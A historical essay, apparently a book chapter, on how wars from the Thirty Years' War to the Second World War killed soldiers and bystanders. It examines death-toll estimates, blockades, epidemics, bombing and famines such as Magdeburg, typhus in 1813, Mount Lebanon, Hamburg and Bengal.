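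Otto Guericke, a city councillor, escaped and left an account, translated in *A Local Apocalypse* (German History in Documents and Images). Every soldier wanted booty. A householder who had something to give could save his family until the next soldier came. When nothing was left, the soldiers beat and tortured people for hidden valuables. Fires broke out, and the wind spread them. The worst of the killing lasted little more than two hours, because the soldiers had to leave the burning city. By ten that night, almost all of the city was ash.

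The soldiers killed deliberately, but their commanders may not have wanted the city destroyed. The commanders had besieged Magdeburg because it would make a good base against the Swedes, and it was useless for that in ruins. Guericke had heard that Count Pappenheim, who led the assault, at first ordered his men to frighten the inhabitants and then could not stop them. Many of the victims suffocated in cellars where they had hidden from the soldiers and the fire.

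Guericke thought nobody could know how many died at Magdeburg. Tilly had bodies thrown into the Elbe, and people were still finding others in the cellars up to a year later. The common estimate was 20,000 dead, including the suburbs, or about two-thirds of the population. When the Swedes entered the ruins in 1632, they counted 449 people.

Magdeburg's population fell from 30,000 to 449, a loss of more than 98 per cent, but not all of the missing had died. If Guericke's figure is right, between 9,000 and 10,000 of them had survived the sack. Some had left as captives or for ransom, and others had fled the city, where almost no houses were left. An unknown number of these survivors died later, elsewhere. Guericke himself was among the missing, and he came back in 1632 as an engineer in Swedish service.

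### How many people did Germany lose?

The same difficulty affects every estimate for the Empire as a whole. The most influential was published in 1940 by Günther Franz, a German agrarian historian who had collected a great many local studies. He concluded that about 40 per cent of the rural population and 33 per cent of the urban population "fell victim to the War and epidemics". For a population of 15 million, that would be a loss of nearly 6 million. But Franz compared populations before and after the war, so his figures also include people who moved away permanently and children who were never born.

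Most of the local studies relied on tax records, comparing a list of the households that owed tax before the war with one from after it. Suppose a village had 100 households in 1618 and 60 in 1650. At five people per household, its population fell from 500 to 300, a loss of 40 per cent. If orphans and lodgers had raised the average household to six by 1650, 360 people remained, and the loss was 28 per cent. If ten of the missing families were living in a nearby town, about 50 of the missing people were alive. Villagers also had a reason to hide households from the tax collector.

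Parish registers record burials and baptisms, so they can show deaths directly. If a parish that otherwise never had more than 25 burials in a year had 187, that is strong evidence that deaths rose sharply. But few registers come with a reliable count of the living, so death rates are hard to calculate, and a refugee's death, if it is recorded at all, appears in the register of the town where she died. In October 1632 everyone in the commune of Illzach, in Alsace, fled to Mulhouse. They went home in February 1633, then fled again later that year and stayed away for some years. A tax collector visiting Illzach in 1634 would have found it empty, though most of its people might have been alive nearby.

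Flight of this kind distorts local figures more than national ones. When a family moves from a ruined village to a German town, the village loses people and the town gains them, and a complete survey would count the family once. Such moves inflate estimates of the national loss only if historians have studied the ruined villages and neglected the towns that took people in. Franz's critics suspect that this happened, and they also complain that he never explained how he got from local studies to a national figure. Few people left Germany altogether. In the Dutch city of Leiden, the share of new citizens born in Germany rose from about 8 to 19 per cent, but such groups were tiny compared with a loss of millions.

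S. H. Steinberg attacked Franz's work in a 1966 book. Outram thinks Steinberg misread it and got his own sums wrong, but English-speaking historians retreated from Franz's figures and for years repeated a loss of "15 or 20 percent", for which Outram could find no evidence. Outram also answers the specific objections to Franz. Larger households could explain the whole loss only if the average had risen from, say, five people to more than eight. Tax collectors knew that villagers hid things and had good reason to look for them. Eckert's burial registers, which do not depend on tax records, point to losses of the same order as Franz's in five German provinces during the worst years, 1631–36.

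Later estimates are closer to Franz's than to Steinberg's. *Climate, peace, and conflict* cites the historian Peter Wilson for a population loss of roughly one-third in the area of present-day Germany. Moss and Kroeker (2025) still used Franz's data for their map of the losses in *Estimated Casualties during the Thirty Years' War*. A loss of about a third seems most reasonable, and 40 per cent is possible. But much of the evidence still depends on Franz's survey, and any figure for Germany averages districts that the armies emptied with others they hardly touched.

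Estimates of battle deaths vary even more. Levy's figure is about two million, from a method that treats every army as if it had fought one major battle a year with all its men. The demographer Boris Urlanis estimated that fewer than 200,000 soldiers were killed in combat and about twice as many died of disease. With his figure, the war would probably still meet Levy's test for a general war, but combat deaths would be a very small fraction of the total.

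### What the Peace of Westphalia preserved

In 1648 the warring powers signed two treaties in the Westphalian towns of Münster and Osnabrück. Sweden received territory on the Baltic and North Sea coasts, and France received Habsburg lands in Alsace. The German princes gained more autonomy, and Calvinists gained legal recognition alongside Catholics and Lutherans. Spain accepted Dutch independence the same year but kept fighting France until 1659. The Habsburgs kept the imperial crown and their own lands, but they could no longer hope to rule Germany as a single monarchy.

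The settlement therefore left many independent powers in place, including the one whose dominance the others had feared. The Empire also survived. The introduction to the discussion by Lind and colleagues points to considerable evidence that it remained flexible and could still develop after 1648, although earlier historians had treated it as an empty shell.

Survivors had to pay for the peace, because Sweden would not withdraw its army without money. The Franconian district, which may have lost 40 to 50 per cent of its people, had to raise 600,000 thalers over the next three years. Magdeburg sent Guericke to the negotiations, where he won recognition of the city's old claim to be subject only to the emperor, provided it could produce the medieval charters, which it could not. In 1666 the ruler of Brandenburg marched an army to its walls, and the city submitted to him.

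Births were slow to make up for the dead. In Grandenborn, baptisms in the ten years after an epidemic in 1636 ran at less than a quarter of their level before 1626. Historians usually date Germany's return to its 1618 population to the early eighteenth century. If it had lost 40 per cent of its people, that implies growth of 0.6 or 0.7 per cent a year. At 0.22 per cent, a plausible rate for normal years before the war, recovery would have taken about 230 years. Even at the faster rate it took two or three generations, and much of Magdeburg was still rubble in 1720.

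## Who died in the wars against Napoleon?

France's enemies in the wars of 1792 to 1815 wrote the balance of power into their treaties. In the Thirty Years' War, that motive is hard to separate from religion and imperial law, but in 1814 four great powers signed a document that gave "a just balance of power" as a reason to keep fighting France. The allies won, and Europe again had several great powers. The wars killed somewhere between 2.5 and 3.5 million soldiers. Estimates of civilian deaths range from 750,000 to 3 million.

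### Seven coalitions

The wars began as a fight between revolutionary France and the monarchies of Austria and Prussia. By 1799, when Napoleon Bonaparte took power, French armies had overrun Belgium, the German lands west of the Rhine and much of Italy. He then defeated Austria in 1805, Prussia in 1806, Russia in 1807 and Austria again in 1809. In *General Introduction*, the historian Alan Forrest notes that scholars generally saw the later wars as Napoleon's attempt to build a world empire. He thinks Napoleon bears much of the responsibility for the civilian and military deaths.

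Between 1793 and 1815 Britain backed seven coalitions against France, and the first five failed. Their members seldom all fought at once. Prussia made peace in 1795 and was still neutral ten years later, when Napoleon beat the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz. Prussia went to war with him the following year and lost most of its army within weeks.

Each victory gave Napoleon more resources for war. *The Reconstruction of Europe*, by the historian Guglielmo Ferrero, describes him draining soldiers, provisions and money from the territories that had submitted to him. The army of about 550,000 that he assembled against Russia in 1812 included Germans, Italians, Spaniards and Poles. Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria did not all fight him together until he had lost that army.

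Britain had a small army and plenty of money. Pen and Sword, the publisher of a book on the coalitions, puts Britain's subsidies at £65,830,228, shared among about thirty allies. This was only 4 per cent of what Britain spent on the wars, but it kept other armies fighting. *Of Blood and Treasure* (Military History Now, 2023) quotes George Canning, the foreign secretary, as saying in 1807 that the British would be "the natural mediators for them all" whenever "the true balance of the world" came to be adjusted.

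In the alliance treaty signed at Chaumont, in eastern France, in March 1814, each of the four powers promised to keep 150,000 men in the field. Britain also promised the other three £5 million for the year, or about £11 for each of their soldiers (the text is in Hansard, the record of the British parliament, *HC Deb 02 May 1814 vol 27 cc622-31*). If Britain later failed to send troops to defend an ally, it could instead pay £20 a year for each missing infantryman and £30 for each cavalryman. Allied soldiers were therefore cheap for Britain. They were also other rulers' subjects, fighting mostly on other people's land, so little of the suffering in the battles Britain paid for fell on its own people.

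The allies said they aimed to end "the miseries of Europe" and secure its future peace by restoring the balance of power. They also formed a twenty-year defensive alliance "to maintain the equilibrium of Europe". Their peace with France in May 1814, reproduced in the University of Southampton's *Treaty of Paris* (2015), was to rest on "a just repartition of force between its States". Governments choose such words for the public, and the four allies also wanted territory. During 1813 Russia, Britain and Austria had each promised Prussia that it would be as great as before its defeat in 1806.

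The allies also demanded more as their chances of winning improved. In November 1813 they offered Napoleon peace with France's borders at the Rhine, the Alps and the Pyrenees, and he hesitated. By the time he signaled he would accept, they had pushed his armies out of most of Germany and wanted France back within its old borders, without Belgium. In the bargaining model, the side whose prospects have improved should get a larger share, but here the terms changed faster than the two sides could agree on them. The allied armies invaded France, and the war went on into the spring.

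### Counting soldiers and civilians

Historians can estimate the French army's losses fairly well because the army kept lists of its men. An official report of 1832 put the losses at 1.7 million. Jacques Houdaille, a French historian, later took one in every 500 names from the army's rolls and calculated that 439,000 men were recorded as dead and 706,000 as missing. He then used civil registers to estimate how many of the missing had gone home, which left about 900,000 to a million dead between 1800 and 1815. Sokolov (2019) checked the result against 8,431 service records and supports a figure of nearly 900,000. Roughly two of these men died of disease, cold or hunger for every one who died in combat.

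Nobody kept such a list of civilians. Parishes and towns recorded burials, but often not the cause, and doctors had no agreed name for typhus, which probably caused most of the epidemic deaths. A count by cause can therefore miss many deaths. Excluding soldiers who died in its hospitals, Paris had about 25,200 deaths in 1814, nearly 5,900 more than the average of the years before and after. Yet deaths under the two headings most likely to include typhus rose by only about 2,100.

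Historians also disagree about which deaths to count. Some start in 1792 and others in 1803. A common estimate of one million civilian deaths includes people killed in France's rebellious colonies. The historian Charles Esdaile has estimated that five to seven million soldiers and civilians died, while another historian cites him for four million.

The preface to *Epidemics Resulting from Wars* (1916), a study by the German doctor Friedrich Prinzing, calls epidemics among civilians the gravest consequence of the Napoleonic Wars. Measured by deaths, that is true only if the highest estimates for civilians are right. By most estimates, more soldiers died than civilians, which was certainly not the case in the Thirty Years' War. But most of these soldiers died of the same diseases, which they spread to civilians in the houses where they slept.

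### Copenhagen, 1807

Denmark was neutral in the summer of 1807 and had a large navy. Napoleon had just allied with Russia and was pressing the Danes to take his side. The British government feared he would get their ships, so it demanded that Denmark hand over the fleet until the war ended. When the Danes refused, Britain landed about 25,000 troops around Copenhagen, and in early September they bombarded the city for three nights.

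The gunners fired shells and rockets into the streets to make the city surrender. They did not aim at the ships, which Britain wanted intact. Unlike deaths from typhus spread by a passing army, these civilian deaths were not incidental, because Britain endangered the inhabitants in order to get the fleet. Estimates of the civilians killed range from about 200 to about 2,000. The British lost 42 men and captured 18 ships of the line, the largest class of warship, along with more than 50 smaller vessels.

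Britain's attack on Denmark was preventive war against a bystander. Denmark had no plan to attack Britain, but its fleet could have shifted the balance at sea. The attack removed that danger and drove Denmark into an alliance with Napoleon that lasted until 1814.

The Norwegians, who had the same king as the Danes, suffered too. They depended on imported grain, much of it from Denmark, and British warships cut off most of the supply. After a poor harvest in 1808, hunger and disease spread, and in 1809 more Norwegians died than were born.

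### Spain and Portugal, 1808–1814

Spain was France's ally when Napoleon sent large numbers of troops there and, in 1808, gave its crown to his brother Joseph. The people of Madrid revolted that May. French soldiers put down the revolt and shot captives, including people armed only with tools they carried for work. For the next six years, French armies fought Spanish, Portuguese and British armies and bands of irregular fighters called guerrillas.

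The French had to take their food from local people, much as armies had in the 1630s. A village might give its grain to a French column and then face a demand from guerrillas, and either side could punish it for helping the other. French commanders shot hostages and burned villages to deter attacks on their men. Allied soldiers were also a danger to civilians. British troops had come to free the Spanish, but when they stormed the city of Badajoz in 1812, they robbed, raped and killed its inhabitants.

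More people died of hunger and disease. Prinzing reports that typhus killed 54,000 of the 100,000 inhabitants of Saragossa, which the French besieged twice in 1808 and 1809, and 18,000 of its 30,000 defenders. In Madrid, far from any siege, requisitions and bad harvests caused a famine in 1811–12 that killed about 20,000 people. The city's poor could not afford bread, and the armies had taken much of the grain and many of the animals that would have carried more.

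One estimate puts Spain's losses at more than 586,000, of whom at least 300,000 were soldiers. This would leave up to 286,000 civilians, but guerrillas are hard to classify, since a farmer who fought in the spring might die of fever at home in the autumn. Portugal may have had as many as 250,000 dead and missing, only about 50,000 of them soldiers. Some of these losses resulted from a decision by Portugal's own defenders. In 1810 Wellington, the British and Portuguese commander, had the inhabitants strip the country ahead of a French invasion and retreat with him towards Lisbon. Starvation drove the French to withdraw, but it also killed many of the refugees.

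### Russia, 1812

The Russian army used the same method on a much larger scale. It retreated for nearly three months, destroying stores along the way, and peasants burned or abandoned the villages on Napoleon's route. His soldiers entered Moscow on 14 September and found that most of its roughly 270,000 people had left. The city was in flames the next day. Historians still argue about who started the fires, though the governor had removed the fire engines. Napoleon waited five weeks for a peace offer that never came, then led his army back through country that both sides had emptied.

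A ruler who uses scorched earth tactics harms his own subjects to beat an enemy. Tsar Alexander needed his peasants' taxes, but in 1812 he stood to lose much more than a year's revenue. The peasants, most of them serfs, had no say in the decision. Those who fled had to find food and shelter elsewhere as winter approached.

Nobody knows how many civilians died in Napoleon's 1812 invasion of Russia. One writer puts Russian military deaths in the campaign at about 400,000, and some have guessed that civilian losses were similar, but no count supports this. The evidence is better for a few towns. Between the middle of 1812 and early 1813, by one doctor's account, gravediggers buried 55,000 bodies in and around Vilna (now Vilnius), where the remains of Napoleon's army arrived in December. Many were soldiers, but Prinzing also records 8,000 deaths among the city's 30,000 Jewish inhabitants. He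 blamed these deaths on Jews taking dead men's clothes, an explanation that partly reflects prejudice. Vilna was full of infected soldiers, many in private houses, and its hospitals were so crowded that visitors had to walk over corpses.

### Typhus in the German lands, 1813–1814

Typhus became an epidemic when the French army reached Moscow, according to Gladyshev (2021), in *Farewell "Gift" of the Great Army*. The survivors carried it west. They kept to a single road as far as the river Niemen, on the border of East Prussia, then scattered, some towards home and others towards French-held fortresses. In Gumbinnen, a Prussian town of 6,000, 20 to 40 people died on many days that winter. East Prussia lost about 20,000 inhabitants.

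The disease faded in spring and might have ended there, but Napoleon raised a new army of very young men and fought the allies in Saxony from April to October 1813. Leipzig took in more than 20,000 sick and wounded soldiers after one battle and more than 30,000 after the next, which was fought outside the city. About 100,000 beaten French soldiers then marched to the Rhine, eating what they could find and leaving their sick in the towns they passed.

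Prinzing collected burial figures for many of these places. The following cover the civilian population.

| City | Deaths in a comparison year | Deaths in 1813 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden | 2,304 (average) | 5,194 | 2,890 |
| Leipzig | 1,443 (average, 1810–12) | 3,499 | 2,056 |
| Königsberg | 2,648 (1812) | 4,403 | 1,755 |
| Erfurt | 554 (average, 1811–12) | 1,585 | 1,031 |
| Breslau | 3,055 (1812) | 3,095 | 40 |

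Breslau's military hospitals were full of typhus patients, but civilian deaths in the city hardly rose, so an army's arrival did not always cause a large increase. In Leipzig, most of the additional deaths were among people of working age. Deaths between the ages of 10 and 60 rose from 437 in 1812 to 1,996 in 1813, while deaths among younger children and older people nearly doubled.

The poor often caught typhus while trying to earn or save a little money. They nursed soldiers in the hospitals, or took them in so that richer citizens did not have to house them. At Hanau, near Frankfurt, people looted the battlefield after a battle in October 1813. A local doctor named Kopp later found whole families in bed with typhus, with the dead soldiers' uniforms and shirts still hanging on the wall. Between 1 December and 4 January, 248 people died in the town, compared with 30 in a normal December.

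Nobody then knew that lice spread typhus, but some officials worked out useful precautions. In Berlin, the doctor Christoph Hufeland isolated typhus patients on one floor of the Charité hospital, had their clothes boiled or burned, and kept the disease from spreading through the building. Frankfurt built hospital barracks outside its walls, which protected the city for a while. Other towns asked to do the same, but French and later Russian generals overruled them and put their sick where they liked. The generals did not want to kill townspeople, but they gave low priority to a danger they could have reduced, so some of the deaths were due to neglect.

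Prinzing estimated that typhus killed 200,000 to 300,000 or more of Germany's roughly 20 million people in 1813–14, though he admitted that the records did not allow an accurate total. A loss of 1 to 1.5 per cent is believable because the French department of Moselle, on the army's line of retreat, recorded 10,329 civilian deaths from the epidemic among 400,000 people, or 2.6 per cent. The epidemic was far less deadly than the plague of the 1630s. About one in ten civilian patients died, and the armies moved on within a year.

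### The settlement at Vienna

The victors met at Vienna from September 1814 to June 1815 to divide what Napoleon had lost. Prussia and Austria became great powers again, Russia expanded westward, and Britain kept control of the sea. France remained a great power, with roughly its 1792 borders. Napoleon escaped from exile and took power again in March 1815, and the allies beat him at Waterloo in June. They then imposed a harsher treaty on France, with an army of occupation, but *The European Balance of Power*, a textbook chapter, calls it relatively moderate.

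The allies nearly fought one another over the spoils. Russia wanted most of Poland, and Prussia wanted all of Saxony, whose king had stayed with Napoleon too long. On 3 January 1815, ten months after Chaumont, Austria and Britain signed a secret defensive alliance with defeated France to hold back Russia and Prussia. Prussia settled for part of Saxony, which calmed its neighbours' fears of its expansion.

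The powers treated the people of these territories mainly as numbers. They set up a statistical committee to count the inhabitants of the disputed lands, so that each ruler could receive a fair number of subjects. The Dutch king received the Belgians, the Austrian emperor received the Venetians and Lombards, and the tsar received most of the Poles whom Napoleon had organised into a duchy. Denmark had already ceded Norway to the king of Sweden in January 1814. The Norwegians resisted by writing a constitution and fighting a brief war, and they entered a union with Sweden in which they kept their constitution.

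In November 1815 Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia renewed their alliance. According to the text in The Gazette, the British government's official journal, each promised to send troops on the terms agreed at Chaumont if France attacked. They also agreed to meet regularly, and in 1818 they admitted France. These consultations became known as the Concert of Europe. They let governments state their aims and object to one another's plans before anyone mobilised, though no state had to obey the others. It is hard to say how much the Concert contributed to peace, since the powers were also exhausted and in debt. (Schroeder later argued that the system they created in 1815 was not a balance at all.) Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimea in the 1850s, but the next war on Levy's list of general wars began in 1914.

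The great powers took less care to keep the peace in smaller countries. After a congress at Laibach in 1821, Austrian troops put down a revolution in Naples. In 1823, nine years after the last French army had left Spain, another marched in with the approval of most of the other great powers to restore the Spanish king to full power.

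## How did the world wars kill people far from the decision to fight?

The two world wars killed between 75 and 97 million people. Many lived far from the fighting, under governments that had not asked them whether to fight. In the Thirty Years' War, an army usually had to come near a village to ruin it. By 1914, governments could cause deaths from much farther away by stopping ships, buying up grain or deciding which of their subjects to feed first.

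### The contests of 1914 and 1939

In 1914 Germany had the strongest army in Europe and a larger industrial economy than any of its neighbours. If it defeated France and Russia, no coalition on the Continent could restrain it, and British ministers feared for their country's security. How far such fears, and Germany's fear of Russia, caused the war is disputed. The war ended Germany's chance of dominating Europe, but the new balance of power was fragile. Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire broke up, Russia lost its western borderlands in revolution and civil war, and the United States, whose troops had helped decide the outcome, withdrew from Europe. Germany still had more people and industry than France, so the balance depended on keeping Germany disarmed.

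By 1939 Germany had rearmed and taken Austria and the Czech lands without a war. Britain and France promised to defend Poland, and went to war when Germany invaded it. After France fell in 1940, Germany controlled most of Europe west of the Soviet Union. Japan had been trying to conquer China since 1937, and in 1941–42 it seized American, British and Dutch possessions across South-East Asia. The Allied victory in 1945 left the United States and the Soviet Union far more powerful than any other country, and neither could dominate the other.

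Britain and France paid no particular attention to the balance of power while they were fighting, according to American Foreign Relations, an online encyclopedia, and nobody found a way to end either war without the complete defeat of one side. Governments raised their demands to make up for what they had already lost. They also put off negotiating, because total victory seemed possible after each success and the timing seemed bad after each defeat. The extra years mattered to bystanders because food stocks take time to run out. The famines in Greece, Persia and Bengal all came in the third year of a world war or later.

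### Counting the dead

| War | Military deaths | Civilian deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 9–11 million | 6–13 million | 15–22 million |
| Second World War | 21–25 million | about 35–54 million | 60–75 million |

The range for civilian deaths in the Second World War comes from subtracting military deaths from total deaths. Some compilers put civilian deaths at 50 to 55 million, which is consistent only with the highest estimates of total deaths.

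Even military deaths are hard to count. In 1914-1918-online's *War Losses* (2014), Antoine Prost counts just over 10 million for the First World War, at least 600,000 more than the totals from the earlier compilers he cites. He includes nearly 182,000 Russian prisoners who died in captivity but leaves out more than 38,000 American soldiers who died of illness before sailing for Europe. Of the 772,000 Ottoman soldiers in his total, about 467,000 died of disease.

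No office registered civilian deaths as war deaths, and Prost distrusts most of the figures. One estimate attributes 600,000 French civilian deaths to the war. But in unoccupied France, 583,000 civilians died in 1917, 722,000 in 1918 and 617,000 in 1919. If 1917 was normal, the next two years had 173,000 extra deaths. Prost attributes these to the influenza pandemic, which he thinks would have killed as many people in peacetime wherever medical care held up. Since 1917 was a war year, the comparison misses any deaths the war was already causing. The German historian Rüdiger Overmans calculated 6 million civilian deaths in all, according to another article in 1914-1918-online.

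Civilians' chances of survival depended greatly on where they lived. Infant mortality fell in Britain during the First World War, but in Russia, the Balkans and the Ottoman Empire, where governments failed to maintain a minimum supply of food and medical care, hunger and disease killed hundreds of thousands of civilians.

More than half of the deaths in the Second World War were in the Soviet Union and China. The Russian government puts Soviet losses at 26.6 million, of whom about 8.7 million were soldiers. Poland lost about 6 million people, a fifth of its population, and most of them were civilians.

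### Killing that governments sought

These totals include both incidental deaths and deliberate killings. In 1915 the Ottoman government began deporting the Armenians of Anatolia towards the Syrian desert. Soldiers, gendarmes and armed bands killed many of the men near their homes and attacked the columns of women and children on the road. Hunger and disease killed many of those who reached the camps. Estimates of the death toll range from 600,000 to 1.5 million.

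War removed the outside pressure that had restrained the Ottoman government. Early in 1914 the European powers had made it accept foreign inspectors for its Armenian provinces. By the spring of 1915 it was at war with Russia, Britain and France. In May those three countries warned that they would hold members of the government personally responsible for the massacres of Armenians, but they were already fighting it and had little left to threaten. Its ally Germany had more influence, but the German chancellor decided that keeping the Ottomans in the war mattered more than the Armenians. The war also gave the government an excuse to treat the Armenians under its rule as traitors, because some Armenians were fighting for Russia.

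Germany and its collaborators murdered about 6 million Jews, half of them Polish citizens. Only about half a million Jews lived in Germany in 1933, and many had emigrated by 1939. Conquest brought millions more under German rule, first in Poland and then in the western Soviet Union, where German units began shooting whole communities in the summer of 1941. War also closed most routes of escape. Germany was short of workers, but this only delayed the killing of those it could use. The ghetto at Łódź made goods for the German army and lasted until August 1944, when the Germans sent most of its remaining inhabitants to Auschwitz.

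Some deliberate killing looked like the old practice of living off the land. Before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, its planners proposed to feed the army with Soviet grain and wrote that tens of millions would starve as a result. Germany carried out only part of the plan, but around 3 million Soviet prisoners of war died in German hands, many of hunger. The army besieging Leningrad had orders to refuse surrender, and most estimates put the civilian dead there at 800,000 or more. The planners intended such deaths because they wanted fewer people to feed.

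### Blockade and requisition

A blockade is meant to weaken an enemy's army and economy, but civilians usually go hungry first, because a government at war gives soldiers priority for food. The Allies blockaded Germany from 1914 until mid-1919. Prost collects estimates of German civilian deaths ranging from 426,000 to 760,000. He can't say how many of these deaths the blockade caused, because the German War Office also severely disrupted the food supply. The total in 1914-1918-online's *War Losses (Germany)* includes 150,000 influenza deaths, which Prost would leave out.

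Mount Lebanon, a mostly Christian district above Beirut, suffered far more for its size. A quarter to a half of its roughly 400,000 inhabitants died between 1915 and 1918. Many of them grew mulberry trees for silkworms and bought grain with money from silk and from relatives in the Americas. The Allied blockade stopped the grain ships, the silk exports and most of the money from abroad. In 1915 locusts ate the crops across Syria and Palestine. The Ottoman army requisitioned grain and pack animals and used the railways for its own supplies, and merchants held back the remaining grain as prices rose.

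People starved in the Muslim towns of Syria as well as in Mount Lebanon, which suggests that feeding the army explains more of the famine than a wish to kill. Some Lebanese nevertheless accused Cemal Pasha, the Ottoman governor of Syria, of starving them on purpose. He did restrict the movement of grain into the district, and he distrusted its Christians as friends of France. He also had little need of its people, who before the war had paid little tax and served in no army. Since 1861 the European powers had guaranteed the district's self-government, which gave any governor reason to fear them if he mistreated it. He lost that reason for restraint when they went to war with the Ottomans. France, the Maronite Christians' traditional protector, was now helping to enforce the blockade, and the Allies were reluctant to let in food that the Ottoman army might seize.

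The prospects for relief were better in Greece. Germany, Italy and Bulgaria occupied the country in the spring of 1941. Greece had imported about a third of its grain, and Britain now blockaded it along with the rest of occupied Europe. The occupiers seized food, and Bulgaria kept the harvest of the fertile north-east for itself. Farmers had no reason to sell for money that was losing its value. Around 40,000 people died in Athens and its port, Piraeus, within about a year. Most estimates of the death toll for the whole country are between 200,000 and 300,000.

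The British government argued that an occupier must feed the people it rules, and that any food Britain let through would free other food for the German army. Germany had little need of the Greeks and left much of the problem to Italy, which could not spare enough grain. But the Greeks had fought on Britain's side, their exiled government was in London, and they had many sympathisers in the United States, whose help Britain needed. Early in 1942 Britain agreed to an exception to its blockade. That autumn Swedish ships began bringing in Canadian wheat under Red Cross supervision, and deaths from hunger fell sharply. Britain could therefore feed an occupied country without giving up the blockade elsewhere.

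### Armies in neutral Persia

Persia declared itself neutral in November 1914 but had no army strong enough to keep others out. Russian troops were already in the north. British forces guarded the oilfields in the south-west, which supplied the Royal Navy, and Ottoman armies invaded from the west. These armies fought back and forth across farming country, taking grain and the animals that carried it. Then the rains failed. Retreating Russian soldiers looted villages after the revolution of 1917, and in 1918 a British force on its way to the Caspian bought grain in districts where people were already starving. Typhus, cholera and influenza killed many of the hungry.

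The historian Mohammad Gholi Majd puts the loss at 8 to 10 million people, nearly half the population, and blames Britain for the famine. Most other historians consider this far too high, and common estimates run from several hundred thousand to about 2 million. Much of the disagreement is about Persia's population before the war, which Majd puts at nearly 20 million and many others at 10 or 11 million. Both can accept a population of about 11 million after the war. Persia held no national census until 1956, so there are no counts from before and after the war to compare, but the lower prewar figure fits better with other estimates of the population before 1914.

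None of the invading armies needed Persian farmers beyond the current harvest or had to fear the Persian government. That government might once have turned to Russia or Britain for help against the other, but in 1907 the two had divided the country into zones of influence. Some British officers did care, and at Hamadan they paid starving people to build roads, which also gave the army roads it needed.

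### The carriers of East Africa

In East Africa, the war killed people the armies relied on to carry supplies. From 1914 to 1918 British, Belgian and Portuguese forces chased a small German army through what are now Tanzania, Mozambique and Zambia. There were few railways, and the tsetse fly killed horses and oxen, so men carried most of the supplies on their heads.

If a carrier sets out with 50 pounds of food, eats two pounds a day, and walks ten days to the front and ten days back, he eats 40 pounds and delivers ten. If the front moves two days further away, he delivers only two pounds. A company of soldiers could therefore need thousands of carriers, and the need grew as the Germans retreated.

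Britain used about a million African carriers and labourers in the East African campaign of the First World War. Some volunteered, but officials and chiefs conscripted many. They did not fight, and the colonies that sent them had gone to war because Britain had. Britain officially counted about 95,000 dead carriers, several times the number of soldiers who died on its side, and the true figure was probably higher. Most died of dysentery, malaria or pneumonia, on short rations and often without blankets. The Germans also forced Africans to carry for them and kept few records. Both sides took food from villages that had just lost their young men. By one estimate, hunger killed another 300,000 people in German East Africa.

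The British army needed many carriers but did not take good care of them, because it could replace those who died. That changed only when the supply of men began to run out in 1917. A Colonial Office official later wrote that the campaign had stopped short of a scandal only because the carriers had suffered most, adding, "who cares about native carriers?" Many carriers deserted, but they could not vote and had no ally.

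### Bombing: Hamburg, 1943

In February 1942 the British government ordered its bombers to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. The largest attack up to then was Operation Gomorrah, the bombing of Hamburg, a port that built submarines, from 24 July to 3 August 1943. Its aim, according to the order for the operation, was the total destruction of the city. British aircraft bombed the city by night, and American aircraft attacked shipyards and factories by day.

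On the night of 27 July, explosive bombs broke roofs and windows in Hamburg, and thousands of small fire bombs set the buildings alight. The fires merged, and the rising heat drew in winds strong enough to knock people down. Many suffocated in cellars, as people had at Magdeburg in 1631. About 37,000 people died in the bombing campaign, and around 900,000 left the city. Hamburg's factories recovered most of their output within months.

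The bombers caused these deaths by deliberately attacking the districts where workers lived, to make life there impossible. The British government would have been satisfied if everyone had fled, but it expected the bombing to kill many people. Some of the dead had worked in war industries, but others were children, who were bystanders by any definition.

Germany needed Hamburg's workers, which gave Britain a reason to harm them. In the first months of the war, fear of retaliation had made both governments cautious about bombing cities, but by 1943 the German air force could no longer retaliate on the same scale. A few people in Britain objected to the bombing, including George Bell, the bishop of Chichester, who protested in the House of Lords in 1944, but they had little effect. Allied bombing killed about 350,000 to 600,000 German civilians over the whole war. American bombers later burned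 most of Japan's large cities, and in August 1945 they dropped two atomic bombs.

### Bengal, 1943: how rice became unaffordable

Bengal was a province of British India with about 60 million people, most of whom lived on rice. An elected ministry with limited powers ran it from Calcutta. The ministry was subordinate to the Government of India in Delhi, headed by a British viceroy, which was in turn subordinate to the War Cabinet in London. The Famine Inquiry Commission's *Report on Bengal* (1945), which the Government of India ordered after the famine, estimated that the famine seriously affected about 6 million people, nearly all of them poor villagers. Industrial workers in Calcutta did not go short of food.

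Japan took Rangoon, the capital of Burma, in March 1942. Bengal had imported only a little Burmese rice, but Ceylon and western India depended on it, and their merchants now bought rice in Bengal instead. Bengal went from net rice imports of 296,000 tons in the first seven months of 1941 to net exports of 185,000 tons in the same months of 1942.

The army expected an invasion and wanted to leave the Japanese nothing to use. From April 1942, government agents in three coastal districts bought rice that officials judged to be more than the inhabitants needed. They bought less than 40,000 tons, too little to cause a shortage, and the authorities later used some of it to feed Calcutta. But the Famine Inquiry Commission thought the purchases convinced farmers that an invasion was coming and made them keep their grain.

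The denial of boats did more lasting damage. Most goods and people in the delta moved by water. On 1 May the government ordered the removal from the exposed area of every boat that could carry more than ten people. Of 66,563 registered boats, only 20,417 were still there in November. Boatmen had taken about 19,500 elsewhere to find work, and the authorities had taken 17,500 to guarded stations and requisitioned, sunk or destroyed another 9,000. Owners received compensation, and officials issued permits for farming and trade, but many boats that could have carried rice in 1943 rotted at the stations. Fishermen lost their catch and their income, and many died. The army also took land from more than 30,000 families.

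In October 1942 a cyclone and three tidal waves struck the west of the province, and a fungus then attacked the main winter crop. In an average year this crop fed Bengal for about 38 weeks, but the harvest at the end of 1942 was enough for only 29. Prices had been rising since the spring and now rose much faster. The table gives the price of rice in Calcutta per maund, a measure of about 37 kilograms. The last two figures come from the economic historian Ó Gráda (2010), in *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'*, and the earlier ones come from the Commission.

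| Date | Rupees per maund |
|---|---|
| April 1938 | 3¼ |
| July 1942 | 8 |
| Early January 1943 | 12½ |
| About April 1943 | 20 |
| Late 1943 (black market) | 40 |

A family that spent ten rupees a month on rice could buy 47 kilograms in July 1942, but only 9 kilograms at the black-market price. In parts of eastern Bengal rice reached 80 rupees. Villagers sold their pots and animals, then their land. By October 1943 at least 100,000 starving people had come to Calcutta.

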